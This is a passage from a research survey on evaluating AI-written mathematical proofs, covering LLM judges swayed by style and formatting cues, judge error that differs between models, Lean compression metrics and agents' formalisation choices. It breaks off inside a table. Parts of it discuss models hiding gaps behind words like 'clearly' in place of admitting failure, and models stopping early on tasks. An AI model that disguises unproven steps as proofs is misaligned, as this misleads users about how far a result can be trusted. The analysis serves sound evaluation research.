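Rewording a judge's prompt can greatly change its results. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried three existing prompts with the same judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, on 204 competition proofs. With one prompt, the judge accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With another, it accepted 87.1% of the correct proofs, and 57.6% of the proofs it accepted were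 correct. These figures imply that the judge accepted more than three times as many proofs with the first prompt as with the second. All three prompts were reasonable requests to check a proof, and researchers could have picked any of them.

Training the judge on human verdicts removed most of the gap between prompts. With the prompt from *The Open Proof Corpus*, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. But when the researchers tested the judge on problems with a known final answer, the corresponding share rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the judge had learned to recognise signs of a bad proof style, such as missing justifications, without becoming much better at following the mathematics. If they're right, a judge of correctness is already partly a judge of compressed claims, though its verdict doesn't show whether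 it is responding to those or to errors in the mathematics.

Other studies also suggest that judges rely on surface cues. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematical problems with checkable answers. The judges tended to favour answers from models that were stronger overall, even when those answers were wrong. Simple features, such as which parts of speech a text uses, predicted 70–75% of the judges' verdicts. The study covered eight judge models and three datasets, so the pattern isn't a quirk of one judge. But it is only a correlation. Stronger models write differently and are also right more often, so even a judge that looked only at the mathematics would give verdicts that were partly predictable from style. Editing the style of the answers while leaving the mathematics unchanged would show whether style itself affects the verdicts.

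Mahdavi and colleagues show how a test set can reward such cues. They wrote a rule that calls a proof correct only if the text contains "---" and the problem doesn't mention a triangle. It was right on 65.1% of the test proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, ahead of GPT-4.1, though rejecting every proof would score 64%. A small classifier that saw only a numerical summary of each text is more worrying, because it reached 75.3% and beat Claude Sonnet 4 by more than five points. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's reasoning models, which often separate sections with "---", wrote more of the correct proofs. Because of such formatting habits, anonymising a proof doesn't fully hide who wrote it.

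In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, two of the seven judges gave slightly higher grades to proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX accounts for about 3% of the variation in those grades. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judging to a method that gives a model a candidate solution as a worked example and measures how well the model then solves closely related problems with known answers. When GPT-OSS-120B ranked solutions to research-level problems this way, its top choice was correct 76.3% of the time, against 67.2% when it acted as a judge. Based on an error analysis, the paper attributes some of the gain to the judge being more easily swayed by style and authoritative-sounding statements, and less reliable at marking down unjustified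 compression.

### Judges of form

All these results concern correctness, so they don't show whether a judge can measure a proof's structure accurately. A judge may correctly reject a proof for a sign error but miss a skipped step, or correctly accept a proof but miscount its lemmas.

ProofRank provides some of the best evidence on form. Petrov and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with human preferences between pairs of correct proofs. It agreed with people 82.1% of the time on which proof relied less on calculation and 85.3% on which was easier to follow, about as often as people agreed with each other. The comparison used only 90 human judgments, all made by coauthors. When a judge instead scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, agreement with people fell to about 66%. It may therefore be better to have a judge compare the severity of compressed claims in two proofs than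 to rate each proof alone.

They also replaced the model that shortens proofs for their conciseness score with xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast, which comes from a different developer. Grok cut the proofs more heavily, so the scores changed, but the ranking of the proof-writing models stayed nearly the same, which is reassuring. If the ranking had changed, the researchers would have needed more human labels to tell which ranking was right.

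In ProofRank, Petrov and colleagues found that their filter for removing wrong or incomplete proofs was 93.5% accurate on a sample of 200 solutions. In 10 of its 13 errors, the filter accepted a solution that was missing an important step. So a filter with high overall accuracy can still be weakest at detecting missing steps, and counting compressed claims depends on detecting them.

The most direct test of a judge of form uses formal proofs. Caldwell (2026, *ProofJudge*) collected 218 contributions to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, that human reviewers had sent back and later accepted in revised form. The judge saw one version at a time and scored it from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including structural clarity and how well it used results already in the library. Caldwell checked whether the accepted version had the higher total. Six judges had accuracies between 63.5%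 and 80.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are clearly better than chance, but there are two reasons not to rely on them too heavily. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the best score, also selected the pairs with significant differences between versions, and it may have picked differences that it detects easily. The test also covers only the total score, so a judge could do well by detecting that a proof duplicates an existing result even if its scores for structural clarity are uninformative.

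The judges were noisy, too. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts flipped. One comparison between two versions of the setup had a p-value of 0.34 in one run and 0.006 in another, so a researcher who ran it once might have reported either no effect or a significant one. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but not errors the judge makes every time.

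None of these studies measured how well a judge identifies lemmas, admissions of failure or compressed claims as separate features. Anyone who reports scores for these features needs to validate the judge themselves.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

The judge's errors distort a comparison most when they are more common for one model than for the other, which is called differential error. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt 1,000 problems and each gives up on 200 of them. The older model writes plain admissions such as "I could not prove this", while the newer one tends to write things like "the remaining case appears to need further ideas". The judge catches 95% of the plain admissions but only 60% of the indirect ones. For each model, it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 800 attempts (a specificity of 98%).

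| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that give up | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 190 | 120 |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 16 | 16 |
| Measured rate of giving up | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The measured rate falls by about a third, although only the wording has changed. A larger sample would only make the researchers more confident that the real rate had fallen, when it hadn't.

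If they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, they can undo the error. The observed rate is made up of the admissions that the judge catches and the attempts that it wrongly flags:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the older model this is (0.206 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.186 / 0.93 = 20%. For the newer model it is (0.136 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.116 / 0.58 = 20%.

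The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the researchers had validated the judge only on the older model and used 95% for both, they would have estimated a rate of 12.5% for the newer one. That is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 13.6%.

A small validation sample would also leave the judge's sensitivity uncertain. A random sample of 100 attempts by the newer model would contain only about 20 admissions. If the judge caught 12 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Using the two ends of that interval in the formula gives true rates of about 32% and 15%, respectively. The experts would need to label several hundred attempts to show that the two models give up equally often.

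The formula also becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing. If it flags 30% of admissions and 25% of everything else, the denominator is 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points. When sensitivity and specificity add to 1, the flags are uninformative and the formula divides by zero.

Rare features are hard to measure even with a good judge. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, for example, models other than o3 admitted failure in 5 of at least 800 incorrect solutions. A judge with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 16 out of 800, so most of its flags would be false. If the observed rate were below 2%, the corrected rate would be negative.

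The correction also assumes that the expert labels are right and that the validation sample resembles the rest of the data. It would fail if the experts had labelled only attempts at easy problems and the newer model became vaguer on hard ones. Even when it works, it gives only a rate for each model. It doesn't show which attempts the judge mislabelled, which we would need to know to compare the two models problem by problem.

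### How common such differences are

Judges' error rates seem to vary with the model that wrote the text. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own. Judges can also get worse as the models they grade improve. *The Open Proof Corpus* also presents a small trained judge that scored at least 83.8% on its test set. When Petrov and colleagues tried that judge on solutions to ProofRank's problems, it scored 71.5%, a drop they attribute to harder problems and stronger models.

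Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, found even larger differences. They removed steps from machine-checked proofs that Rust programs work as intended, and had models fill the gaps. A judge then decided whether the new steps meant the same as the original ones, which is a question of content and so closer to correctness than to form. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly judged 91% of the outputs of OpenAI's small gpt-oss model, but only 54% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5 mini, the judge they finally chose, had an average accuracy of 92.7%, but its accuracy still ranged from 86% to 99% depending on which model's outputs it judged.

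Some of this variation may have little to do with how models write. A weak model's outputs are mostly wrong, so a judge that rejects nearly everything will have high accuracy on them, even if it can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is another reason to report sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour text from their own model family. Xie and Wang measured how often each judge accepted steps that were not equivalent to the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 18.0% of such steps from its own family and 8.4% from others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance rate was 6.8 points lower for its own family than for others, and GPT-5.2 accepted none from any family. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no self-preference after accounting for proof quality. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, three of four judges were least accurate on their own proofs,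 though accuracy doesn't show whether they were too lenient or too harsh.

Using a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison is therefore a sensible precaution, but that judge may still recognise one model's admissions more easily than another's, as in the example above.

### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that mathematics mostly doesn't need a judge. If a model can translate a theorem into Lean and prove it there, nobody has to grade the prose. The only thing left to check is whether the Lean statement means the same as the original theorem, and Miranda would use judges only for that. Miranda criticises *QEDBENCH* for putting over 1,000 hours of expert work into grading informal proofs.

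This proposal is convincing as a way to check correctness. Several judges can share the same blind spot, whereas how persuasive a proof sounds has no effect on Lean's checker. The formal statement can still fail to match the original, and the mismatches Xena found in OpenAI's October release show that this is a real difficulty, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and easier for a person to check.

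A proof checker doesn't help with form, however, because it certifies that a proof is correct but doesn't assess how it is written. One of Caldwell's examples is a Mathlib contribution whose first version re-proved a result already in the library. The accepted version replaced the argument with a single line, though Lean accepts both versions. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built from such contributions, likewise treats human review as necessary for deciding whether to merge correct code into the library.

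Formalising a proof can also erase the features that a reasoning-shape metric is supposed to measure. Whoever translates the earlier "clearly divisible by 6" proof into Lean has to replace the compressed claim with an argument that the software accepts. Any lemmas in the Lean version may come from the translator and not from the model that wrote the prose. If a model gives up, Lean would show that there is no complete proof, but not whether the model admitted this or stopped without saying so.

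A proof checker can still make the judge's job easier. Researchers could use Lean to establish which proofs are correct, so that the judge only has to label the form of the original prose. But this would limit the sample to proofs that somebody had managed to formalise in full. If models formalise well-organised proofs more easily, the sample would contain too many of them.

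## Testing whether the lemmas do any work

Once a proof is written in Lean, researchers can remove a lemma and measure exactly how much longer or shorter the proof becomes. The method comes from proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects.

### What it costs to remove a lemma

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. If the assumptions Γ prove A, and A together with the assumptions Δ proves C, the cut rule lets us conclude C from Γ and Δ alone. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that there is a procedure for rewriting any proof in the standard systems of first-order logic without cuts. As Aryal explains it, the procedure moves each cut up the proof, towards the assumptions. When a cut on a compound statement such as "B and D" reaches the steps that build and use that statement, cuts on B and D replace it. Because these parts are simpler, the procedure eventually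 removes every cut.

The rewritten proof may be much longer, since it needs a fresh copy of the lemma's argument wherever the old proof cited the lemma. Suppose the argument has size s, each citation costs c, and the proof cites the lemma k times. This part of the proof has size s + kc with the lemma and ks without it, so the lemma shortens the proof only if

s(k − 1) > kc

With s = 40 and c = 2, proving a lemma once and citing it three times takes a total length of 46, compared with 120 for repeating its argument each time. For a single use, the lengths are 42 with the lemma and 40 without it. When k = 1, the left side is zero, so a lemma used once can never shorten a proof, however long its argument is.

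The savings multiply when lemmas depend on other lemmas. If a theorem uses a lemma twice, that lemma uses another one twice, and so on through a chain of ten, the proof without lemmas contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the last lemma's proof. In the worst cases, which Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found around 1980, the growth exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. Although lemmas are dispensable in principle, removing them is not always practical. In 1984, the philosopher George Boolos described an inference whose derivation takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

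### Intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs

In Lean, an author usually states an intermediate claim inside a proof with the command "have". Lean turns the text into a proof term, a tree in which each node is one step. Aryal measured the size of each tree as written (|π|), after removing every intermediate claim (|π_cf|), and after keeping only the claims that save space (|π_opt|). A claim used u times, with an argument of size |p|, saves space when (u − 1)·|p| > u + 1. This is the inequality above with c = 1 and one extra step for naming the claim.

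Aryal compares the sizes with three measures, all in bits:

- compression, κ = log₂(|π_cf| / |π|), is how much the author's claims shorten the proof;
- compressibility, χ = log₂(|π_cf| / |π_opt|), is how much the best selection of those claims would shorten it;
- redundancy, ρ = log₂(|π| / |π_opt|), is how far the written proof exceeds that best size.

So κ = χ − ρ. For example, a proof might have 14 steps of its own and two lemmas like the one above, one used three times and the other once. Its size as written is 14 + 46 + 42 = 102. Without lemmas it is 14 + 120 + 40 = 174. The best version keeps only the first lemma and has size 14 + 46 + 40 = 100. This gives χ = 0.80, ρ = 0.03 and κ = 0.77. If the proof had only the single-use lemma, its size would be 56 with the lemma and 54 without it, so κ would be negative.

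Aryal randomly selected 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's October release and compiled them against Mathlib, which served as the human baseline. The study also covers three smaller AI-written collections: a formalisation of results on sphere packing, solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and 29 proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were too few to test. Because Mathlib is unusually polished, Aryal added two human-written research projects, each aimed at a particular theorem. Aryal measured only proofs with at least 10 steps.

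| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Claims with no use | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Claims with one use | 74% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

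Most of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because OpenAI's proofs state intermediate claims more often. A proof can be larger with its claims only if it has some. Among proofs that do, the share that are larger is about 85% for OpenAI (40/47), 76% for Mathlib (13/17) and 79% for the human research projects (26/33). The claims that human authors state therefore usually fail to shorten the proof too.

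The excess is also small. OpenAI's average redundancy of 0.071 bits means that its proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with the best selection of their own claims, compared with about 1% for Mathlib. The difference is very consistent, though. A randomly chosen OpenAI project has higher redundancy than a randomly chosen Mathlib project 95% of the time, and higher redundancy than a randomly chosen human research project 85% of the time.

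Aryal writes that many of OpenAI's intermediate claims "do no work", which seems too strong. Only 2% of them have no use. Deleting any of the others without moving its argument elsewhere would leave a later step unsupported. If the imitation explanation were right, deleting a claim should leave the rest of the proof intact, but that is rare in these formal proofs.

### Repetition that the author never named

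A proof can also waste space by repeating an argument that its author never made into a claim. Redundancy doesn't measure this, because it covers only the claims the author wrote. Aryal therefore removed all the claims from each proof, looked for any repeated argument worth naming, and calculated what share of the available compression the author's own claims could achieve. The share was 73% for Mathlib, 61% for the human research projects, 31% for OpenAI and 14% for sphere packing.

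At their best, OpenAI's claims save 0.035 bits per proof, against 0.029 for Mathlib. OpenAI's share is lower because its proofs have 0.115 bits available to save and Mathlib's have only 0.039. A good part of that difference comes from automation. Lean has commands that find routine arguments automatically and write the details into the proof term, often with a lot of repetition, and an author can't name anything inside those details. Mathlib has the same problem where it relies on such commands. Its proof that a certain 8 × 8 matrix has determinant 1 contains 561,653 nodes. Naming the repeated parts would reduce it to 21,052, but the author's layout saves nothing.

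OpenAI's proofs call automation five times as often as Mathlib's (21% against 4%). Among proofs that call none, OpenAI's realise 55% of the available compression, Mathlib's 86% and those from the human research projects 82%. These are probably the fairest figures. The gap between OpenAI and Mathlib is smaller here than the one between 31% and 73%, but automation doesn't explain what remains, and OpenAI also trails the human research projects.

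The search recognises only exact repeats. If a proof argues that 2 and 3 are relatively prime and later argues in the same way that 4 and 5 are, a mathematician would see one general lemma about consecutive integers, but Aryal's method would find no repetition. The method is therefore a weak test of abstraction, which is much of what mathematicians value in a lemma.

### First impressions that the controls overturned

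Several of Aryal's early results changed or disappeared:

- OpenAI's proofs looked longer than Mathlib's because of how the model writes, but most of the extra length comes from automation. The median theorem takes 27 steps in OpenAI's projects and 18.5 in Mathlib, but 29 in the human research projects.
- OpenAI's proofs also looked slightly more compressible by their own claims. Without automation, there was no clear difference.
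- With the first 67 projects, OpenAI's separately stated lemmas seemed to save more space than Mathlib's. With 94 projects, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.11).
- A simple statistical model of Mathlib's proof steps found OpenAI's steps no more surprising than Mathlib's. Among proofs without redundant claims, OpenAI's were more surprising, at 3.37 bits per step against 3.13. The redundant claims were so predictable that they had hidden the difference.

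The third of these matters most for a lemma score. The 40% figure covers claims inside a proof, but a judge reading a paper would mostly count results with their own statement and proof. Writing out these results in full wherever they are cited would make the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as large and the median Mathlib project about 2.1 times as large. By this test, OpenAI's separate lemmas save at least as much space as human ones.

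The last result is relevant to imitation because a model that had picked up a habit of writing "have" would be expected to produce predictable claims and use each only once. But the overall mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs doesn't resemble Mathlib's much. The distance between the two is 5.8 times the distance Aryal found between random parts of Mathlib and the rest, and 3.4 to 3.9 times after corrections for automation. Subject matter may explain some of this difference, since the comparison of steps doesn't control for it.

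Aryal also checked the measuring software against theorems that the results had to obey. One theorem limits how much a proof can grow when its cuts involve only simple statements. Results from the first version violated this limit in more than half of the Mathlib proofs where it could be tested, which exposed two bugs. Compilation failures cause a bias that is harder to fix. The smaller collections used older versions of Lean, and 20% of the sphere-packing theorems and 11% of the Putnam ones no longer compiled. Longer proofs break more often, so those samples over-represent short ones.

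### Claims that other proofs can reuse

A lemma used only once today may be useful to someone else later if its author stated it where others can cite it. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics humans care about differs from the mass of all valid deductions in that people can compress it through layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems. Asher and Pellegrino (2026) apply this idea to whole libraries in *Lean Census*. They count inline claims, facts that an author proves inside a longer proof with "have" or the similar command "suffices", so no other proof can cite them.

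| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text in declarations with exactly one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Humans | 0.21 | 31% |
| CSLib (computer science) | Humans | 0.31 | 36% |
| PhysLib (physics) | Humans | 0.64 | 43% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% |

All four AI-generated libraries have more inline claims than the three human-written ones. The extra claims are spread across many proofs rather than concentrated in a few very long ones. Nearly a fifth of the theorems in Atlas have five or more inline claims, against fewer than one in a hundred in Mathlib. AI-generated proofs also state 12 to 21 new facts per hundred steps, compared with 6 to 8 in human-written ones, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

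Whether this counts as good or bad decomposition depends on the metric. Asher and Pellegrino treat an inline claim as a fact that perhaps should have been a lemma, so a high count is a sign that the author didn't decompose the proof enough. A judge that counts every separately argued claim as a lemma would give the same proof a high score. Atlas could come first on one metric and last on the other. Anyone scoring lemma decomposition in Lean has to decide whether inline claims should raise or lower the score.

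The gap is also less clear than it looks in the table. Within Mathlib, the average ranges from 0.03 inline claims per theorem in one area to 0.52 in another, though much the same community writes and reviews all the areas. PhysLib, which humans also wrote, averages more than any of them. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which the community keeps outside the main library, averages 0.89, the same as Tau Ceti and more than FormalFrontier. People evidently also write this way when they only want to prove one theorem.

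The human and AI libraries overlap on reuse. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti both fall between CSLib and PhysLib in how much of their text is used exactly once. Only CSLib Frontier and Atlas stand out. In both, Asher and Pellegrino found long chains of lemmas that each serve only the next one, so the lemmas split proofs into steps but not into parts that other proofs could share.

In this study, "human-written" means that people review every contribution, even if an AI system drafted some of it. The comparison is therefore partly between reviewed and unreviewed code. Asher and Pellegrino also chose their measures from several dozen candidates because they illustrated the differences well. They haven't yet tested whether the measures improve when somebody tidies a library. Because they studied only six libraries besides Mathlib, they don't claim to have estimated the effect of AI authorship.

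### What agents choose to work on

Finished code doesn't show who chose the lemmas or when. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, come closer to observing those choices. They restored nine human Lean projects to their state before each saved change, more than 6,000 changes in total. At each point they asked an AI agent to "take the next step" and compared what it did with what the humans had done. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all three.

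In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and work on something else first. Definitions, lemmas and theorems with such a gap accounted for 92% of Claude's modifications, 80% of Gemini's and 59% of GPT-5.2's, but only 19% of the humans'. The agents also tended to work near a project's basic facts or its main theorems, and avoided the densely connected lemmas in the middle that link the two. Humans spent more of their effort in the middle, where the plan of a proof tends to be.

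Humans deleted 4,913 definitions during the projects, while the agents deleted between 57 and 618 when starting from the same states. Humans often changed several connected definitions together, but 69–82% of the definitions that agents edited had no link to anything else in the same change. Some of the gap-filling was also premature, since in 25–48% of cases, depending on the agent, the humans later changed the statement whose gap the agent had chosen to work on.

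This suggests that the agents mostly filled in the parts of a decomposition that humans had made, but it doesn't show that they couldn't make their own. A "sorry" is an obvious thing to work on when an agent is asked only for the next step, and an agent facing an unsolved problem has no human plan to follow. Claude did add 4,640 definitions of its own, though this was fewer than half as many as the humans added. Repeating the experiment with the gaps unmarked, or with an instruction to improve the plan, would help show what the agents can do without a human decomposition to fill in.

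Agents may be better at choosing lemmas to use than at writing lemmas for others to use. A December 2026 paper reportedly measures "compression debt", the extent to which a proof spells everything out instead of splitting the argument into named lemmas that later work can cite. The figures come from Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an article that a language model wrote, so they need checking against the paper. According to Barlark, the researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with Mathlib and the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. Humans and agents were both less likely to build on theorems with high debt, and after accounting for a theorem's length, the agents' choices matched the humans'. But the agents' proofs had far more debt and were roughly twenty times as long as human proofs of statements of similar length.

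If that is right, the agents don't write the kind of lemmas they prefer to use. But the factor of twenty is hard to reconcile with Aryal's medians, which show that OpenAI's theorems are about as long as those in human research projects. The discrepancy may be because Aryal's medians cover every theorem in a project, most of them minor, while the newer comparison covers only main theorems.

### What a size test leaves out

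In the earlier proof that 6 divides n³ − n, one lemma is that n³ − n is even and the other is that it is a multiple of 3. The proof uses each lemma once, so neither passes the size test. Yet splitting 6 into 2 and 3 is the whole idea of the proof. A model that found the proof by looking for those two facts would get the same score as a model that added the lemma headings afterwards. The size test measures only compression, but a lemma can also guide the search for a proof or give the reader a place to pause.

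Human practice supports this. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once, despite years of review by people who care about brevity, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them are pointless.

Size also depends on what one counts. *Par for the Proof* (2026), which uses agents to shorten working Lean proofs, gives the example of a two-word proof, "by grind". It calls a powerful automatic command and can take three times as long to check as the longer proof it replaces. Such a proof would be very short by Asher and Pellegrino's word count but might be enormous by Aryal's node count.

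Mathlib may be an unfair standard. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes a community that continually adapts old code and manages technical debt, the extra work that builds up from earlier shortcuts. AI-generated libraries have had months at most for such work. OpenAI still does worse than Aryal's human research projects, which are a better match but come from only two efforts. Barlark reports that maintenance shortens human proofs by only a few percent over several years. If so, refactoring explains little of the difference in length, though it could explain some of the difference in structure.

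Agents can also tidy proofs when asked. *OPAL* (2026) had agents clean up Lean libraries and compared the results with human changes to the same code. In the 40 of 56 tasks that the agents completed, their median improvement was 9.6 times the human one. Human changes are usually small and incremental, so this doesn't mean that agents are ten times better at tidying. But it does mean that an untidy proof may reflect the agent's goal more than its ability, and that a tidy one may have gained its lemmas long after the argument was found.

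The formal code may not even follow the same argument as the paper. Aryal cites a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For one estimate, the written proof needs four additional derivatives, while the formal result it cites uses five. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't certify it. If the two versions can differ in their mathematics, they can also differ in their lemmas. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is also hard to know what produced either version. In an unpublished prompt, OpenAI could have asked for short lemmas, or for code that compiles as soon as possible.

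For these reasons, Aryal's results are good evidence about how OpenAI's formal proofs are laid out but weak evidence about how its model reasons. Researchers would need to test an ordinary written proof directly to learn whether its argument depends on its lemmas.

### Deleting and corrupting lemmas in written proofs

The simplest test is to delete a lemma and its argument, then ask mathematicians whether the rest still follows. Without the lemma about multiples of 3, the last line of the proof that 6 divides n³ − n does not follow. If a proof stated that n divides n³ − n but never used that fact, the rest would still follow without it.

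Expert readers may fill the gap without noticing. Any mathematician knows that one of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, and might accept the shortened proof. Readers should therefore have to name the first step that lacks support, not just give a verdict. They should also see some unedited proofs and some that are missing an equally long passage that isn't a lemma. Otherwise, a drop in acceptance could just mean that readers dislike proofs with gaps. Replacing these readers with LLM judges is risky, given how often ProofRank's filter failed to detect a missing step.

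Corrupting a lemma can also test whether the model itself relies on it. Researchers could give a model the start of its own proof, with "a multiple of 3" changed to "a multiple of 4", and let it continue. The altered claim is false, since n³ − n is 6 when n = 2. A model that relies on the lemma might carry the error forward and conclude that 4 divides n³ − n. It might instead correct the error, which would show that it had at least checked the lemma. If it concludes that 6 divides n³ − n without correcting the error, it probably wasn't using the lemma.

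That last inference isn't safe on its own, because the model may have repaired the lemma in reasoning it didn't print, or may already know the theorem. Using new problems and corrupting lemmas whose truth isn't obvious would help. Repeating the test many times with true, false and irrelevant lemmas would give a rate for each. The more those rates differ, the more the model's later steps depend on the content of its lemmas.

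Neither edit shows how the model found the proof, because an editor can add a lemma to a finished proof and make it essential by moving part of the argument into it.

### Giving the lemmas to a fresh solver

Useful lemmas should help somebody else solve the problem. To test this, researchers could give the statements of the lemmas to a model that hasn't seen the proof, and compare its success rate with and without them. In a third set of attempts, the model should receive true but irrelevant lemmas of similar length, since extra text alone might help or distract it.

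Suppose the solver succeeds in 32 of 100 attempts with irrelevant lemmas and 55 of 100 with the real ones. The gain is 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 36. If the solver had succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts without help, there would be too little room for improvement to detect a gain.

A gain can be misleading if a lemma gives the answer away. The agent in *LEAP* once produced a subgoal identical to its original goal. A solver given that subgoal as a lemma would only have to repeat it. So the test should also measure how hard the lemmas are to prove. Say a solver proves a theorem in 20% of attempts without lemmas. It proves each of two lemmas 70% of the time, and the theorem 80% of the time once it has both. If these successes are independent, the solver has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 39% chance of completing the whole proof with the lemmas, nearly double its chance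 without them. With the circular subgoal, its chance is 0.2 × 1 = 20%, the same as without lemmas.

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out a related test for formal proofs. It gives a coding agent access to a Lean library of results about numerical algorithms, then measures the time, tokens and code the agent needs to formalise proofs from new papers. Access could slow the agent down, because searching for a useful result might take longer than proving one from scratch. The test therefore also checks whether the savings are larger for papers that the library covers well and for proofs that cite it more. A similar check would suit written proofs. If a solver improves just as much when it never uses the lemmas it received, the lemmas probably aren't responsible for the improvement.

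Even a large gain would show only that the lemmas can help a search, not that they helped the original one. To test whether they did, researchers would have to stop the model from splitting the problem into lemmas while it works. This ban might lower the model's success rate simply because it is awkward to follow, so a comparison group should get an equally awkward rule that still allows lemmas, such as a ban on a common word.

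## Testing admitted failures and skipped steps together

Researchers can test lemmas separately, but they should read the scores for giving up and for compressed claims together, because the same gap in an argument can lead to either one. A model that can't show that 3 divides n³ − n might write "I could not show divisibility by 3", or it might write "this is clearly divisible by 3". If it switches from admitting the gap to hiding it with "clearly", its giving-up rate falls even though it hasn't proved anything more.

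Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt the same 100 problems and solve 50. Of the other 50, the older model admits failure on 20 and presents false proofs for 30. The newer one admits failure on 5 and presents false proofs for 45. The newer model solves no more problems and presents 50% more false proofs, even though its giving-up rate is 5% rather than 20%. A model that really had improved could have the same 5% rate, as the last column shows.

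| | Older model | Newer model, same ability | Newer model, better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Admitted failures | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| False proofs | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Share of unsolved problems with an admission | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Share of claimed proofs that are correct | 63% | 53% | 68% |

The share of claimed proofs that are correct distinguishes the two newer models, but the giving-up rate does not. Users also need that share to decide how far to trust a proof. A judge that misses softly worded admissions of failure would count some of them as claimed proofs, making the models even harder to compare.

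Some of the extra false proofs may contain plain mistakes rather than compressed claims. To show that skipped steps are replacing admitted failures, researchers would look at problems where the older model stopped and the newer one presents a proof. If the newer proofs often have an unsupported step just where the older attempts ended, the newer model is probably skipping steps where the older one admitted failure. A rise in the total number of compressed claims would be weaker evidence, because the newer model might also be writing "clearly" more often in correct proofs.

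### Why a model stops

A model may admit failure for several reasons. It may be unable to solve the problem however long it works, or it may have used up its budget of money, time or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). Training may have made it tend to stop early. Or it may be right to stop, because more work would rarely have helped or the problem has no solution.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
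|---|---|---|
| Inability | Many fresh attempts with a generous budget | They all fail |
| Exhausted budget | Raise the limit | The model solves more problems |
| Habit of stopping | Keep the limit and tell the model to continue | It often succeeds with budget it already had |
| Well-judged stop | Compare its stops with what it can actually solve | It rarely stops on problems it could have solved |

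These causes can overlap. A model that stops on a problem beyond its ability is both unable to solve it and right to stop. But its stops are well judged in general only if it also keeps going on the problems it can solve.

### A rule against stopping early

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for the habit of stopping. The benchmark has 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly lecture notes and textbooks. In each task, the model has to prove a theorem stated in Lean and write any definitions and lemmas it needs that Mathlib lacks. The model can spend up to $200 per task and ends a run by reporting the task solved or unsolved.

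In early experiments, models often reported a task unsolved after spending only a small part of the money budgeted for it, so the researchers began rejecting most such reports made before 10% of the money was spent. The model then received a message that began "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet", with instructions to keep building the missing theory.

| Model | Runs forced to continue | Of these, later proved | Tasks solved | Tasks solved if the first stop had counted |
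|---|---|---|---|---|
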